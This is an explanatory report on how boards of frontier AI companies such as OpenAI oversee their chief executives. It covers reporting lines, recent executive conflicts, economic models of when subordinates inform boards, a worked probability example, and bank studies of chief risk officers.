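# Board oversight and executive conflict in frontier AI companies

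## Who answers to whom in an AI company

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for a company. It appoints the chief executive, supervises how they run the company, and can remove them. A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, a unit of Alphabet; Elon Musk's xAI; Meta; and, in China, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Since 2023 some of these companies, above all OpenAI, have had serious quarrels between the chief executive and the people around them, and much has depended on what the board knew and who had told it.

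Management is everyone who runs the company from day to day, including the chief executive, the finance chief, the heads of research and sales, and the people under them. A manager's reporting line determines whom they answer to, who sets their pay and who can dismiss them. For example, when Brad Lightcap gave up his post as OpenAI's chief operating officer in April 2026 to lead "special projects", he was to report directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a memo described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). All reporting lines lead up to the chief executive, who answers to the board.

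The *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) describe the usual division of labour between a company's board and its management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, maintains the principles as a guide for lawmakers and companies. The board guides strategy, reviews budgets and large purchases, oversees risk management, and selects the chief executive and, when necessary, replaces them. Management does the rest of the work of running the company, which is most of it.

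Most directors serve part-time. In July 2026, The Information, a technology news site, listed OpenAI's directors as Altman and seven others: the co-founder of another software company, the chief executive of Quora, the head of an infrastructure investor, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and former leaders of the Gates Foundation, Sony's legal department and the National Security Agency. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees at the time. Those seven learn about the company largely from the papers they receive before meetings and the presentations they hear during them, and in most companies the chief executive has a large say in both.

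The board depends on the chief executive for information, and even an honest chief executive has to choose what to leave out. The OECD principles acknowledge that directors from outside management typically have less access to information than managers do. They suggest giving these directors access to particular people below the chief executive, such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, who is responsible for measuring and limiting the company's risks.

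An independent director has no job at the company and no tie to it that the board thinks would compromise their judgement. This independence is desirable in a supervisor, but it also leaves the director with few ways of finding out what goes on inside the company. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance at Henley Business School, argues in Newsday's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) that American technology bosses often fill their boards with allies or well-known figures who may not know what is happening at the company.

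Putting insiders on the board does not obviously solve the problem. In November 2023, three of OpenAI's six directors worked at the company. They were Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Brockman and Sutskever therefore helped to supervise Altman as directors while working under him as executives. When that board removed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023) and that this had hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities (Newsio, 2023).

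### Four meanings of "reporting to the board"

The natural remedy is for the board to hear from someone besides the chief executive. Under direct board reporting, an executive below the chief executive answers to the board or one of its committees, or may bring them information without the chief executive's consent. People use the phrase "reports to the board" for at least four arrangements, which protect the executive to very different degrees.

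An executive has a full reporting line to the board when the board hires them, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Every chief executive has one. Lower-level executives seldom do in the United States, but they commonly do in countries such as Germany, where companies have two boards. A supervisory board, which has no company executives but often includes employee representatives, appoints a management board, which normally includes most of the top executives. A German chief executive who wants to replace the finance chief therefore has to persuade the supervisory board.

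In a double reporting line, someone reports to both the chief executive and the board. A common example is the head of internal audit, whose in-house team checks whether the company's controls work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (2024), the profession's standard-setting body, requires this person to report directly to the board, which must authorise their appointment and removal. It recommends that they report to the chief executive for administrative purposes, because that rank gives them access to senior managers and the authority to challenge them. The board only provides "input" to senior management on their pay. The Institute also describes how management can weaken the arrangement while leaving it formally in place, such as by withholding records, cutting the audit budget or pressing auditors to change their findings. The head of audit may also answer to the finance chief while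 auditing a department that the finance chief runs.

Employees who have a right to raise concerns with the board still answer to the same boss. An accountant who suspects that the books are false, for example, might use a confidential contact point provided by the board's audit committee, as the OECD principles recommend. A company's chief lawyer may have a similar right, with more standing. In both cases the information can reach the directors without the chief executive's permission, but someone else still sets the sender's pay and can dismiss them. Because the channel alone doesn't protect staff from retaliation, under the same principles boards should also ensure that they can report "without fear of retribution".

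The weakest arrangement is the occasional private session. At the end of a meeting the directors ask the chief executive to step outside and put some questions to the finance chief, say, or to the outside auditor. The initiative lies with the directors, so they have to know what to ask, and the chief executive knows perfectly well who stayed in the room. (Some countries also require independent directors to meet by themselves from time to time. This lets them speak freely, but it brings them no new information.)

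These arrangements can be combined. A head of internal audit who works to the Institute's standards has a double reporting line, meets the board without senior management present, and must report to the board any disagreement with senior managers that may impair the audit team's work. When it is unclear what a company has set up, one can usually find out by asking who can dismiss the person concerned and whose permission that person needs before talking to a director.

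In November 2026 NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, said that it would hire a chief compliance officer who would "report to the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee" of its board. That could mean reporting to the committee alone or to an executive as well. How freely the officer can bring the committee bad news about the chief executive depends on who sets the officer's pay and who can dismiss them, and the announcement does not specify either.

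By contrast, the reporting lines that have made news at OpenAI are mostly between managers. According to Fortune (2026), Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had reported since August 2025 to Fidji Simo, then head of the applications business, rather than to Altman. A year later the lines had changed again. *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026) describes Simo and Lightcap as out and Brockman as running daily operations, with Altman still chief executive. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman telephoned Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that August to say that her time at the company was ending, eight months after she had started. An executive in that position who disagrees with the people at the top has to consider whether the disagreement is worth risking the job.

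### Kinds of conflict

Conflicts with a chief executive also come in several kinds, and a board learns of them in different ways.

Private disagreement is presumably the most common kind, and outsiders hear about very little of it. An executive may raise it only with the chief executive, or may take it to directors in confidence. In 2023, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the board in confidence about problems with Altman's management. This account comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

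Excluding executives from decisions is even less visible, because they keep their titles. Fortune, citing a report in The Information, wrote in April 2026 that Altman had left Friar out of key financial meetings, including one on a subject she had previously helped to discuss. If the report is right, this is also a problem for the board, because a finance chief cannot tell directors about a discussion she did not hear.

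Public criticism usually comes from people who are leaving or have left. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (CBS News, *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*). In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, and they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three also argued that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

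The last case is an attempt to remove the chief executive. Only the board can do this, though executives may prompt it or, like Sutskever, vote on it as directors. People also change sides. According to 凤凰网, Murati was the first to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, signed it too. So it is risky to infer from someone's complaint to a board what they want the board to do.

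### What is unusual about these boards' task

Most of this could happen at a supermarket chain. Three features of frontier AI companies make the board's position harder.

Much of an AI company's value lies in staff who can resign. A mining company still has its mine after its board dismisses the chief executive, but an AI company may lose the researchers it depends on. Altman once told The Information that he could go and live on a beach tomorrow "and that would be fine", but that if some key technical people did the same "we'll be in very bad shape" (Victor, *The People Who Make OpenAI Run Fast*). By February 2026 half of xAI's founding team had gone, and the company had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Researchers who can easily find work elsewhere are in an equally strong position to resist a chief executive or a board,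 and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used their leverage on the chief executive's behalf. Not every researcher has this leverage. OpenAI dismissed three in 2026 even though they had been involved in its investigation of a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Founders also run several of these companies: Altman at OpenAI, Musk at xAI, and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Kakabadse describes an American culture of "leader heroes", founders seen as the only people who can lead their companies through trouble. Even a board with the legal power to dismiss a founder may have to reverse the dismissal if the board, or the company's investors and staff, share this belief. Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of its co-founder Jensen Huang in November 2026, said publicly that it did not intend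 to bring him back, and six days later voted unanimously to do so, Newsday reported. Founder status may not fully explain the reversal, because the board also cited input from senior levels of the US government.

The third feature is that some of the worst risks fall on outsiders. In an ordinary company, a director who protects the shareholders' money also guards against much of what could go wrong. But if someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, or a model causes damage its makers did not intend, the victims may own no shares and have no contract with the company. The standard advice to directors is poorly suited to such risks. The OECD principles tell boards to take account of affected communities, but also say that directors are not expected to resolve major societal challenges through their duties alone. They look to policymakers to make companies bear the costs they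 impose on others. Where such rules are missing or late, if the board does not consider outsiders, possibly no one with power over the company will. OpenAI and Anthropic have written a duty to consider outsiders into their founding documents.

### The episodes by date

Training frontier models is not the main business of Nvidia or Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. The list includes them because their boards recently acted against a founder or accepted his departure.

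- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman; four days later it agrees to his return.
- May 2024: Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI and criticises its priorities in public.
- February 2026: Departures from xAI reach half of its founding team.
- April 2026: Press reports say that Altman has excluded Sarah Friar from key financial meetings.
- August 2026: Greg Brockman tells Denise Dresser that her time at OpenAI is ending.
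- October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, who publish a letter in reply.
- 12 November 2026: Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia; the board reinstates him on 23 November.
- Late 2026: Automattic's board puts Matt Mullenweg on leave, against his will by his own account in TechCrunch's *Automattic’s board forces CEO Matt Mullenweg into leave of absence*.

The evidence on these episodes varies widely in quality. Sworn testimony is the best evidence of what people did and said, because witnesses face cross-examination and penalties for lying. The litigation between Musk and OpenAI, which went to a jury in 2026, put some of it on record. The companies' own documents rank second, since they are reliable about a company's commitments but much less so about its motives. Long investigations based on many interviews rank somewhat lower. Hao's book draws on more than 300 interviews with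 about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees, but readers cannot check most of what those people told her. Single press reports from unnamed sources, such as the one about Friar's meetings, are weaker still, followed by open letters and company replies, whose writers all have a stake in the outcome. On the general question of whether a direct line to the board does any good, the best evidence is statistical, but it comes from other industries, mainly banking, and may not apply to AI companies. Economic theory can be used to work out when such a line should help, given certain assumptions about what executives and directors want, but not to show that those assumptions hold at OpenAI or anywhere else.

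## Economic theory: when a board gains by hearing from the chief executive's subordinates

Economists describe the relation between a board and its chief executive as an agency problem. The board (the principal) relies on a chief executive (the agent) who knows more than it does and has somewhat different goals. The chief executive may want a bigger company than the owners do, or may simply want to keep the job. Paying the chief executive for results helps, but no contract covers everything, so someone has to check what the chief executive does. Subordinates are an obvious source of information. Whether the board gains by listening to them depends on what they know, what they want, and how the chief executive behaves once they can speak to the board.

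### Who knows what

Much of this literature starts from Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results and setting the rewards. Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and measuring "decision control". They argue that when the people who manage decisions bear little of the financial consequences, other people should control those decisions, because otherwise managers can approve their own bad ideas. The board is the controlling body at the top of a company.

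Control requires knowledge, and some knowledge is hard to pass on. In a simple firm, one or two people have all of it. In what Fama and Jensen call a complex organisation, it is spread among people at every level. Size is only a rough guide to complexity. Research universities are often small, but they count as complex because professors and administrators each know things the others don't. A frontier AI company is presumably complex in the same way. A handful of engineers may know that a model behaved oddly in testing, and they could need an afternoon to explain to a director who has never trained a model why that matters.

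People who work together also learn a good deal about each other with almost no effort, and Fama and Jensen think a board has to use that knowledge. They expect the board of a large company to include several top managers, to ask each of them about the others, and to seek information from lower-level managers about the top ones. Outside directors arbitrate when the managers disagree. They also expect that top managers "can effectively be fired only with consent of the board", which protects the flow of information. This amounts to an argument for letting managers report directly to the board and protecting them from reprisals.

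Their method deserves some caution. They assume that existing forms of organisation have survived because they deliver what customers want at the lowest price, and they then explain why each form does so. But competition has had little more than a decade to eliminate bad arrangements at OpenAI and its rivals. They also expected subordinates to be protected from reprisals but did not measure whether they were. American executives below the chief executive seldom have such protection in writing. The word "effectively" may allow for informal protection, since a chief executive who dismissed the finance chief without warning the board would have to explain why. Alternatively, many boards may hear less from subordinates than the theory requires.

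Fama and Jensen's remarks on nonprofits are relevant to OpenAI because a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors. If the managers of a listed company perform badly, an outsider can buy the shares and replace them, so shareholders can tolerate a board with influential insiders. Nobody can take over a nonprofit this way, so Fama and Jensen expect few or no insiders among the voting members of its board. By that standard, OpenAI's 2023 board had too many insiders, since half its members worked at the company. Trustees of nonprofit universities are mostly donors and not experts on research, so they rely on faculty senates, appointments committees and outside peer review. Universities tend to write such structures into their charters or by-laws.

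### Why a chief executive keeps things back

A board that is more willing to intervene may learn less from its chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, 2007) shows how this can happen, and *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) summarizes the model. In this model, the board advises the chief executive and can also overrule them. It does both better with more information, which it depends on the chief executive to provide. The chief executive likes receiving advice but doesn't want to lose control.

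Suppose the company must choose the size of a project, *s*. The right size is *a*, a number between 0 and 1, which the board can work out only if the chief executive has briefed it. The chief executive can withhold the briefing but cannot falsify it. They would also like the project to be larger than it should be, by an amount *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the size it wants:

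- Board's payoff: −(*s* − *a*)²
- Chief executive's payoff: −(*s* − *a* − *b*)²

If the board always made the decision, the chief executive would brief it. A briefed board sets *s* = *a*, and the chief executive loses *b*². An unbriefed board has to guess, so it chooses the average value of *a*, which raises the chief executive's expected loss to *b*² plus the variance of *a*.

But real boards do not always make the decision themselves. In the model, the chief executive first chooses whether to brief the board, and the board then chooses how hard to try for control. The chief executive suffers a personal loss if the board succeeds. Control is worth more to a board that knows *a* than to one that must guess, so a briefing makes intervention more likely. A friendly board, which is reluctant to confront the chief executive, will seldom intervene even when fully informed, and the chief executive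 accepts that small risk in return for advice. Above some level of board independence, the risk becomes too large and the chief executive stops briefing the board. The best board for the company is the most independent one that the chief executive will still brief.

Harris and Raviv (2005) reach a related result in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, where insiders and outsiders each have private knowledge of different things. When outsiders control the board, the insiders may not give it full or accurate information. In the version that Adams and colleagues summarise, shareholders do better under insider control if the insiders' knowledge matters sufficiently more than the outsiders' and also matters enough relative to the insiders' bias. Frontier AI companies plausibly meet the first condition, but the disputes described in the previous section are largely about the second.

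A board may also have the legal right to decide but very little control in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A superior who knows less than a subordinate, and whose interests are not too different, does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. They intend this to cover a board and its management, among other pairs.

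Their model also gives a condition for when a chief executive will help the board to inform itself. Let *E* be the probability that the board finds out enough to choose for itself, and *e* the probability that the chief executive does. The chief executive's favourite plan is worth *b* to them, and the board's favourite plan is worth a fraction *β* of that. Before the cost of effort, the chief executive expects

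*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb*.

The first term covers the case where the board knows which plan it prefers and chooses it. The second covers the case where the board does not know and approves the chief executive's plan. Background information that makes it easier for the board to work out its preference raises *E*, and each unit of increase is worth (*β* − *e*)*b* to the chief executive. So they share the information if *β* is greater than *e*, and otherwise withhold it. As an invented example, suppose the chief executive values their own plan at 10 and the board's at 4, and has an 80% chance of having a plan ready. Raising the board's chance of being informed by ten percentage points then lowers the chief executive's expected payoff by 0.4. Chief executives have the most reason to withhold information when they are well prepared and their aims differ from the board's, which is also when the board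 most needs it.

Overload and urgency shift real authority further towards management. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can delay a product to check it, when something better will replace the product on a fixed date. The shorter the product's life, the less thoroughly the superior checks it. They remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. Part-time directors of an AI company are in much the same position when they are asked about a model that a rival may overtake within weeks.

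The argument so far assumes that the board learns about the company through the chief executive. A direct line between the safety chief and the board weakens that assumption. If the safety chief can brief the directors, a chief executive who withholds information loses their advice and still fails to keep the information from them, so even a strict board might be well informed. However, the chief executive can respond by telling the safety chief less. Adams and Ferreira's model does not include subordinates, so it cannot show how far this response would go. If the reports that Altman left Friar out of financial meetings are right, they suggest that chief executives can respond this way in practice.

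### Why a subordinate would speak

Informing on a boss rarely helps a subordinate's career. *Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (Raheja, 2005) models a board on which it can, because the outside directors have a say in who becomes the next chief executive. Inside directors know more than outside directors about the quality of the company's projects, and the outsiders use the prospect of the top job to motivate them to reveal what they know. If the chief executive misbehaves, an insider can tell the outsiders, who then join the insiders in dismissing the chief executive. The threat of dismissal alone may be enough to prevent the misbehavior.

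Raheja concludes that the best mix of insiders and outsiders on a board differs from company to company. It balances insiders' incentive to speak against outsiders' ability to reject poor projects and outsiders' difficulty coordinating with each other. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law and stock exchange rules pushed boards towards a high proportion of outsiders. Raheja warned that this could be disastrous for certain types of companies, according to Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005).

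Adams and colleagues call the model clever but find it hard to reconcile with how executives behave. Insubordination by a management team seems to be very rare, and people who report wrongdoing tend to suffer for it. When Sherron Watkins became worried about the accounts at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, she took her concerns to the chief executive, Ken Lay, rather than to the outside directors. The objection is serious but mostly anecdotal. An effective threat of exposure is also hard to observe, because a chief executive who behaves well out of fear gives subordinates nothing to report.

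There may be a second reason to speak besides the hope of promotion: being able to afford the consequences. *Are all inside directors the same* is suggestive here. The study, *Are all inside directors the same* (2011), found better performance at companies whose inside directors also sat on other companies' boards, especially where monitoring was difficult. An executive whom other companies value has less to fear from a dismissal. (They may also simply be a better executive, which would explain the result without any informing.)

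Under the incentive Raheja describes, a deputy who will become chief executive if the current one is removed has a reason to report real problems, but also to exaggerate small ones. Outside directors who need the deputy's information cannot easily tell the two apart.

### Restraint without the board

Subordinates can also restrain a chief executive without telling the board anything. *The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2009; journal version 2011) describes a model in which subordinates do this by holding back effort. The chief executive is entirely selfish, is about to retire, and can take anything out of the company except the capital they have committed to leave behind. A younger manager below them will take over, and that manager's effort now raises both this year's cash flow and the company's later value.

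Call the capital left behind *k* and the manager's effort *s*. The manager works until a little more effort adds no more to the discounted future value of the company than it costs. The chief executive leaves a little more capital only if the manager's response pays for it:

(extra cash per unit of effort) × (extra effort per unit of capital) = 1.

The second factor is positive only if capital and the manager's effort are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable to the future company. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chief executive who plans to strip the company can take 10. If leaving 2 behind persuades the manager to work hard enough to raise the total to 14, the chief executive can take 12. The chief executive then invests in the company's future purely out of self-interest. *Internal Governance of Firms* (Rajan, 2009) describes such a chief executive as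 acting in a more "public-spirited and far-sighted way", even when shareholders are powerless.

The restraint works best when the chief executive and the manager each produce a substantial share of the cash. A chief executive who produces nearly all of it has no need to please the manager. If the manager produces nearly all of it, learning to be chief executive is worth little to them because it adds little to the cash they will later control. The assumption that the manager expects to take over is plausible, since Acharya and colleagues find that nearly 80% of new chief executives at large American companies were among their company's top executives the year before.

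The economic model has a limit when applied to AI companies. In the model, the manager defends the company's future value because they will share in it, so a cyberattack on a hospital by someone using the company's AI matters to them only if it damages the company. Staff who hold shares may therefore restrain a chief executive who is wasting the company's money but support one who is risking other people's safety.

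Holding back effort is a mild form of leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of an organisation in decline can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But where leaving is easy, people may not bother to complain, and those who care most about quality are often the first to go.

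Both effects should be strong among star researchers, who can often find another job within days. A researcher with an offer from a rival need not fear dismissal and can speak bluntly to a director, but the offer also makes it tempting to leave without raising the problem. The board may then lose its best informants and learn of the problem from a resignation letter. Those who remain are, on average, more comfortable with how the chief executive runs the company, so directors who question them later will hear that all is well.

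A threat to leave is also stronger when many staff would leave together. Losing one safety researcher, however able, does a company little commercial harm, but losing several hundred engineers could ruin it. Threats to leave therefore work best for causes that many staff share, and their largest common interest may be the value of their equity. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 to get their chief executive back. Hirschman also noted that people who leave an organisation still bear the effects of what it does to everyone. A researcher who thinks a company's models endanger the public would expect to remain in danger after resigning, and so has more reason than a disappointed customer to stay and fight, or to keep complaining from outside.

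### The case for a strict chain of command

One drawback of letting subordinates communicate directly with top management is that it can discourage managers from hiring the best people. Guido Friebel and Michael Raith examined this problem in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2004). If a subordinate can talk to top management directly, top management may discover that the subordinate would do the manager's job better, and replace the manager. The manager foresees this and hires someone weaker. Requiring all communication to pass through the manager removes the threat, so the manager can safely recruit the best person available. Top management loses some information but gets a more capable organisation, and can be better off overall.

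In an AI company, the board corresponds to top management and the chief executive to the manager. Friebel and Raith's argument seems weaker for star researchers than for ordinary staff, because researchers' papers and job offers make their ability visible even if they never meet the directors. A chief executive racing against rivals also needs strong researchers. The argument is much stronger for a head of safety or a chief risk officer, because a weak person in such a post does the chief executive little harm in the short run and may even make life easier. If the board chooses the officer, the chief executive can't pick a weak one, but may still pick weak people for the officer's team. The argument therefore counts most heavily against a half-measure in which the chief executive hires the officer and the officer then reports to the board.

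Aghion and Tirole raise a different objection. In their model, the subordinate investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*)*b*, where *E* is the probability that the superior knows enough to overrule them and *b* is the subordinate's benefit from getting their preferred project. The subordinate therefore investigates less as *E* rises. Similarly, a chief executive who expects the board to use a rival's briefing to second-guess every plan will develop fewer plans. Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior gains from being somewhat overloaded, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere. They add that subordinates with several superiors may play them off against each other. For example, a head of research who loses an argument with the chief executive could try again with a friendly director.

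However, they contrast their model with those in which everyone knows in advance what counts as a wrong action, such as embezzlement. In those models, more checking produces better behaviour. This suggests where to limit a direct line to the board. The chief executive loses no initiative worth having if an officer tells the board that a model went out without the required safety tests, but may lose some if the officer says the company should have built a different model. Many disputes at AI companies involve both kinds of complaint, for instance when someone argues that a test was so hurried that it hardly counted.

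A board can also be too ready to dismiss the chief executive. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a chief executive can take a step that benefits the company but is personally burdensome. A strong board can later cut their pay by threatening to replace them. The chief executive expects this and does not take the step. A board that can replace the chief executive only when there is a clear gain does better, because taking the step then protects the chief executive. If a direct line to subordinates regularly gives the board grounds for dismissal, it may also discourage such steps.

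Chief executives also influence these arrangements. In a model by Hermalin and Weisbach, which Adams and colleagues also describe, a chief executive who has performed well bargains over both pay and supervision. The board concedes more on supervision because it already thinks its independence is about right, so giving up a little does almost no harm, while every dollar of extra salary is a cost. If direct lines from subordinates to the board follow the same logic, the founders of the most successful companies will face the weakest ones. Comparisons of companies with and without direct lines may therefore also reflect differences between their chief executives.

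### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in any given quarter there is a 10% chance that a serious problem exists. The chief executive reports it to the board 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 quarters there would be 100 problems. The chief executive would report 30 of them and keep quiet about 70. They would also be silent in the 900 quarters without a problem. When the board hears nothing, the chance that a problem exists is

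70 ÷ (70 + 900) = 7.2%.

The board began with a 10% chance, so the chief executive's silence has told it very little.

Now add an officer with a direct line, who reports 80% of problems, whether or not the chief executive does, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the quarters without one. Of the 70 problems that the chief executive kept back, the officer reports 56 and misses 14. Of the 900 quiet quarters, 45 bring a false alarm and 855 bring silence. When both are silent, the chance of a problem is

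14 ÷ (14 + 855) = 1.6%.

Altogether the officer raises 80 true alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm is right 80 ÷ 125 = 64% of the time. In 24 of the true alarms, the chief executive has reported the same problem. The line exists for cases in which the chief executive has said nothing, and the officer's alarms in those cases are right 56 ÷ 101 = 55% of the time. Nearly half of them are false, even though the officer is honest and quite competent, because serious problems are rare.

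Now suppose the officer wants the chief executive's job, or has fallen out with them, and raises a false alarm in 30% of the quiet quarters. The board now gets 270 false alarms.

| What the board hears | Chance of a problem: disinterested officer | Chance of a problem: officer who wants the chief executive out |
|---|---|---|
| Silence from both | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| An alarm from the officer, whatever the chief executive reports | 64% | 23% |
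| An alarm from the officer, silence from the chief executive | 55% | 17% |

The officer's alarms have lost most of their value, but silence is still reassuring, because when someone looking for a reason to complain finds none, that is good evidence that there is none. In the extreme case, the officer raises an alarm every quarter and the board is back at 7.2%. The same happens if the officer fears the chief executive and reports only what the chief executive has already disclosed.

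Even the hostile officer's alarm can justify an inquiry. The alarm has a 17% chance of being right, so an inquiry that would prevent the whole loss from a problem is worth opening if that loss is more than about six times the cost of inquiring (1 ÷ 0.17). If this officer and the chief executive are both silent, the chance of a problem is 2.2%, and the loss would have to be about 46 times the cost (1 ÷ 0.022). But a 17% chance is usually too low to justify dismissing the chief executive on the officer's word.

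This calculation assumes that the officer is as good at finding the problems the chief executive hides as at finding the others. A chief executive who controls the officer's access to meetings and records can make the hidden problems harder to find. If the officer finds only 40% of them, they miss 42 of the 70, and the chance that a problem exists when neither person reports one is 42 ÷ (42 + 855) = 4.7%. Most of the benefit is then lost, and the board cannot tell this from the reports it receives.

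### Predictions

A few episodes at a few companies cannot confirm or refute any of these theories, particularly since outsiders mostly hear about the cases that ended badly. But they can make some of the theories more or less plausible as descriptions of AI companies.

- **Withholding.** If Adams and Ferreira are right, a chief executive tells the board less once it has shown that it will intervene. A chief executive who kept briefing a hostile board fully would count against them.
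- **Protection.** On Fama and Jensen's account, executives whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone bring bad news to the board earlier than those who lack this protection.
- **Succession.** Raheja's model implies that the people who inform on a chief executive tend to be candidates for the job. Informants with nothing to gain would suggest that other motives matter more.
- **Urgency.** Following Aghion and Tirole, directors check less when a release is close and a rival is near, and their formal right to stop it goes unused.
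- **Hiring.** By Friebel and Raith's reasoning, a chief executive who must accept a direct line fills the post with someone weak, unless the board makes the appointment.
- **Staff pressure.** From the model of Acharya, Myers and Rajan, one would expect chief executives to yield to staff over the company's future value more readily than over harm to outsiders.
- **Exit.** Hirschman's argument suggests that where rivals hire freely, many critics resign before they approach the board, and that boards give way to threats of mass departure but seldom to a single resignation.
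- **Bargaining.** If Hermalin and Weisbach's logic extends to direct lines, these lines weaken after a chief executive's successes and grow stronger after a failure.

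## Studies of other industries and surveys of experts

If boards benefit from hearing from the chief executive's subordinates, companies that give those subordinates a direct line to the board should get into less trouble than other companies. There are too few frontier AI companies to test this statistically, so most of the evidence comes from banks. Hundreds of American banks publish details of how they organise risk management, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 hit them all at about the same time. Researchers can therefore compare whom each bank's chief risk officer reported to in 2006 with how much the bank lost over the next two years.

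### Chief risk officers who reported to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) provides the most direct comparison. It covers 372 US banks, whose shareholders lost 38% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Only 85 of these banks, mostly larger ones, published enough to show whom the risk officer reported to. Shareholders of those 85 lost 26% on average.

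Aebi and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how much the outcome differed between groups of banks after adjusting for characteristics such as size, capital, lending and the make-up of the board. The table gives some of their estimates, in percentage points, compared with banks that had neither reporting line.

| Outcome and sample | Officer reports to the board | Officer reports to the chief executive |
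|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' return in the crisis (85 banks) | +24.1 | −27.8 |
| The same, adjusting for more facts about the board (55 banks) | +32.6 | −37.1 |
| The same as the first row, adjusting also for losses in the 1998 crisis (75 banks) | +29.4 | −31.5 |
| Profit in 2007–08 as a share of 2006 equity (85 banks) | +9.5 | −16.6 |

These effects seem implausibly large for a difference in reporting lines. Going by the first row, shareholders of an otherwise typical bank would have lost about 2% if the risk officer reported to the board and about 54% if the officer reported to the chief executive.

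The estimates also rest on very few banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of the 85 banks and to the chief executive at six. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, the group's average would have fallen by ten points. All the estimates are statistically significant and have the same sign in every version, but this consistency is less reassuring because every version relies on some or all of the same 13 banks.

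The comparison group is a mixture too. Aebi and colleagues' averages suggest that about 20 of the other 72 banks had a risk officer on their executive board with neither reporting line. Those officers presumably reported to someone else, such as the finance chief, which was common before the crisis. Many of the remaining banks may have had no chief risk officer. So banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse than banks where the officer ranked lower or did not exist. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive focused on growth may neglect the officer's concerns. That could explain why the officer didn't help, but it doesn't obviously explain why the bank did worse than one without such an officer. The difference could be due to chance, or banks with unusual risks may have been more likely to create the post.

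Other arrangements that sound prudent showed little benefit in the same data. Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse unless it met often. By one set of estimates, a committee had to meet between six and seven times a year to offset the worse performance associated with having one, and the average was about four. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some versions of the analysis they did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues think that boards may have pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, a direct line to the board is useful only to the extent that directors want to hear about risk.

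### How much standing the risk officer has

Reporting lines are only one part of a risk officer's position. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a manuscript that the *Journal of Finance* published the following year, built an index of the whole. They followed 72 US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks, from 1995 to 2010. Together these held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. The index combines six facts:

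- whether the company has a chief risk officer;
- whether that person is an executive officer;
- whether they are among the five best-paid executives;
- how their pay compares with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance;
- whether that committee meets more often than average.

The index does not include the risk officer's reporting line. Ellul and Yerramilli also tested a version that added whether the main risk committee of managers reports to the board instead of the chief executive, and the results were similar. The study is therefore evidence for a strong risk function in general, but it does not show whether a line to the board is a useful part of one.

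Their main outcome is tail risk, defined as the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% a day across the sample. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index, a substantial but not extreme improvement, was associated with tail risk 5.4% lower in the following year when they compared different companies, and 13.2% lower when they compared each company with itself over time. On the larger estimate, the average loss on those days falls from 4.7% to about 4.1%. An effect of this size is much more believable than those in the reporting-line study.

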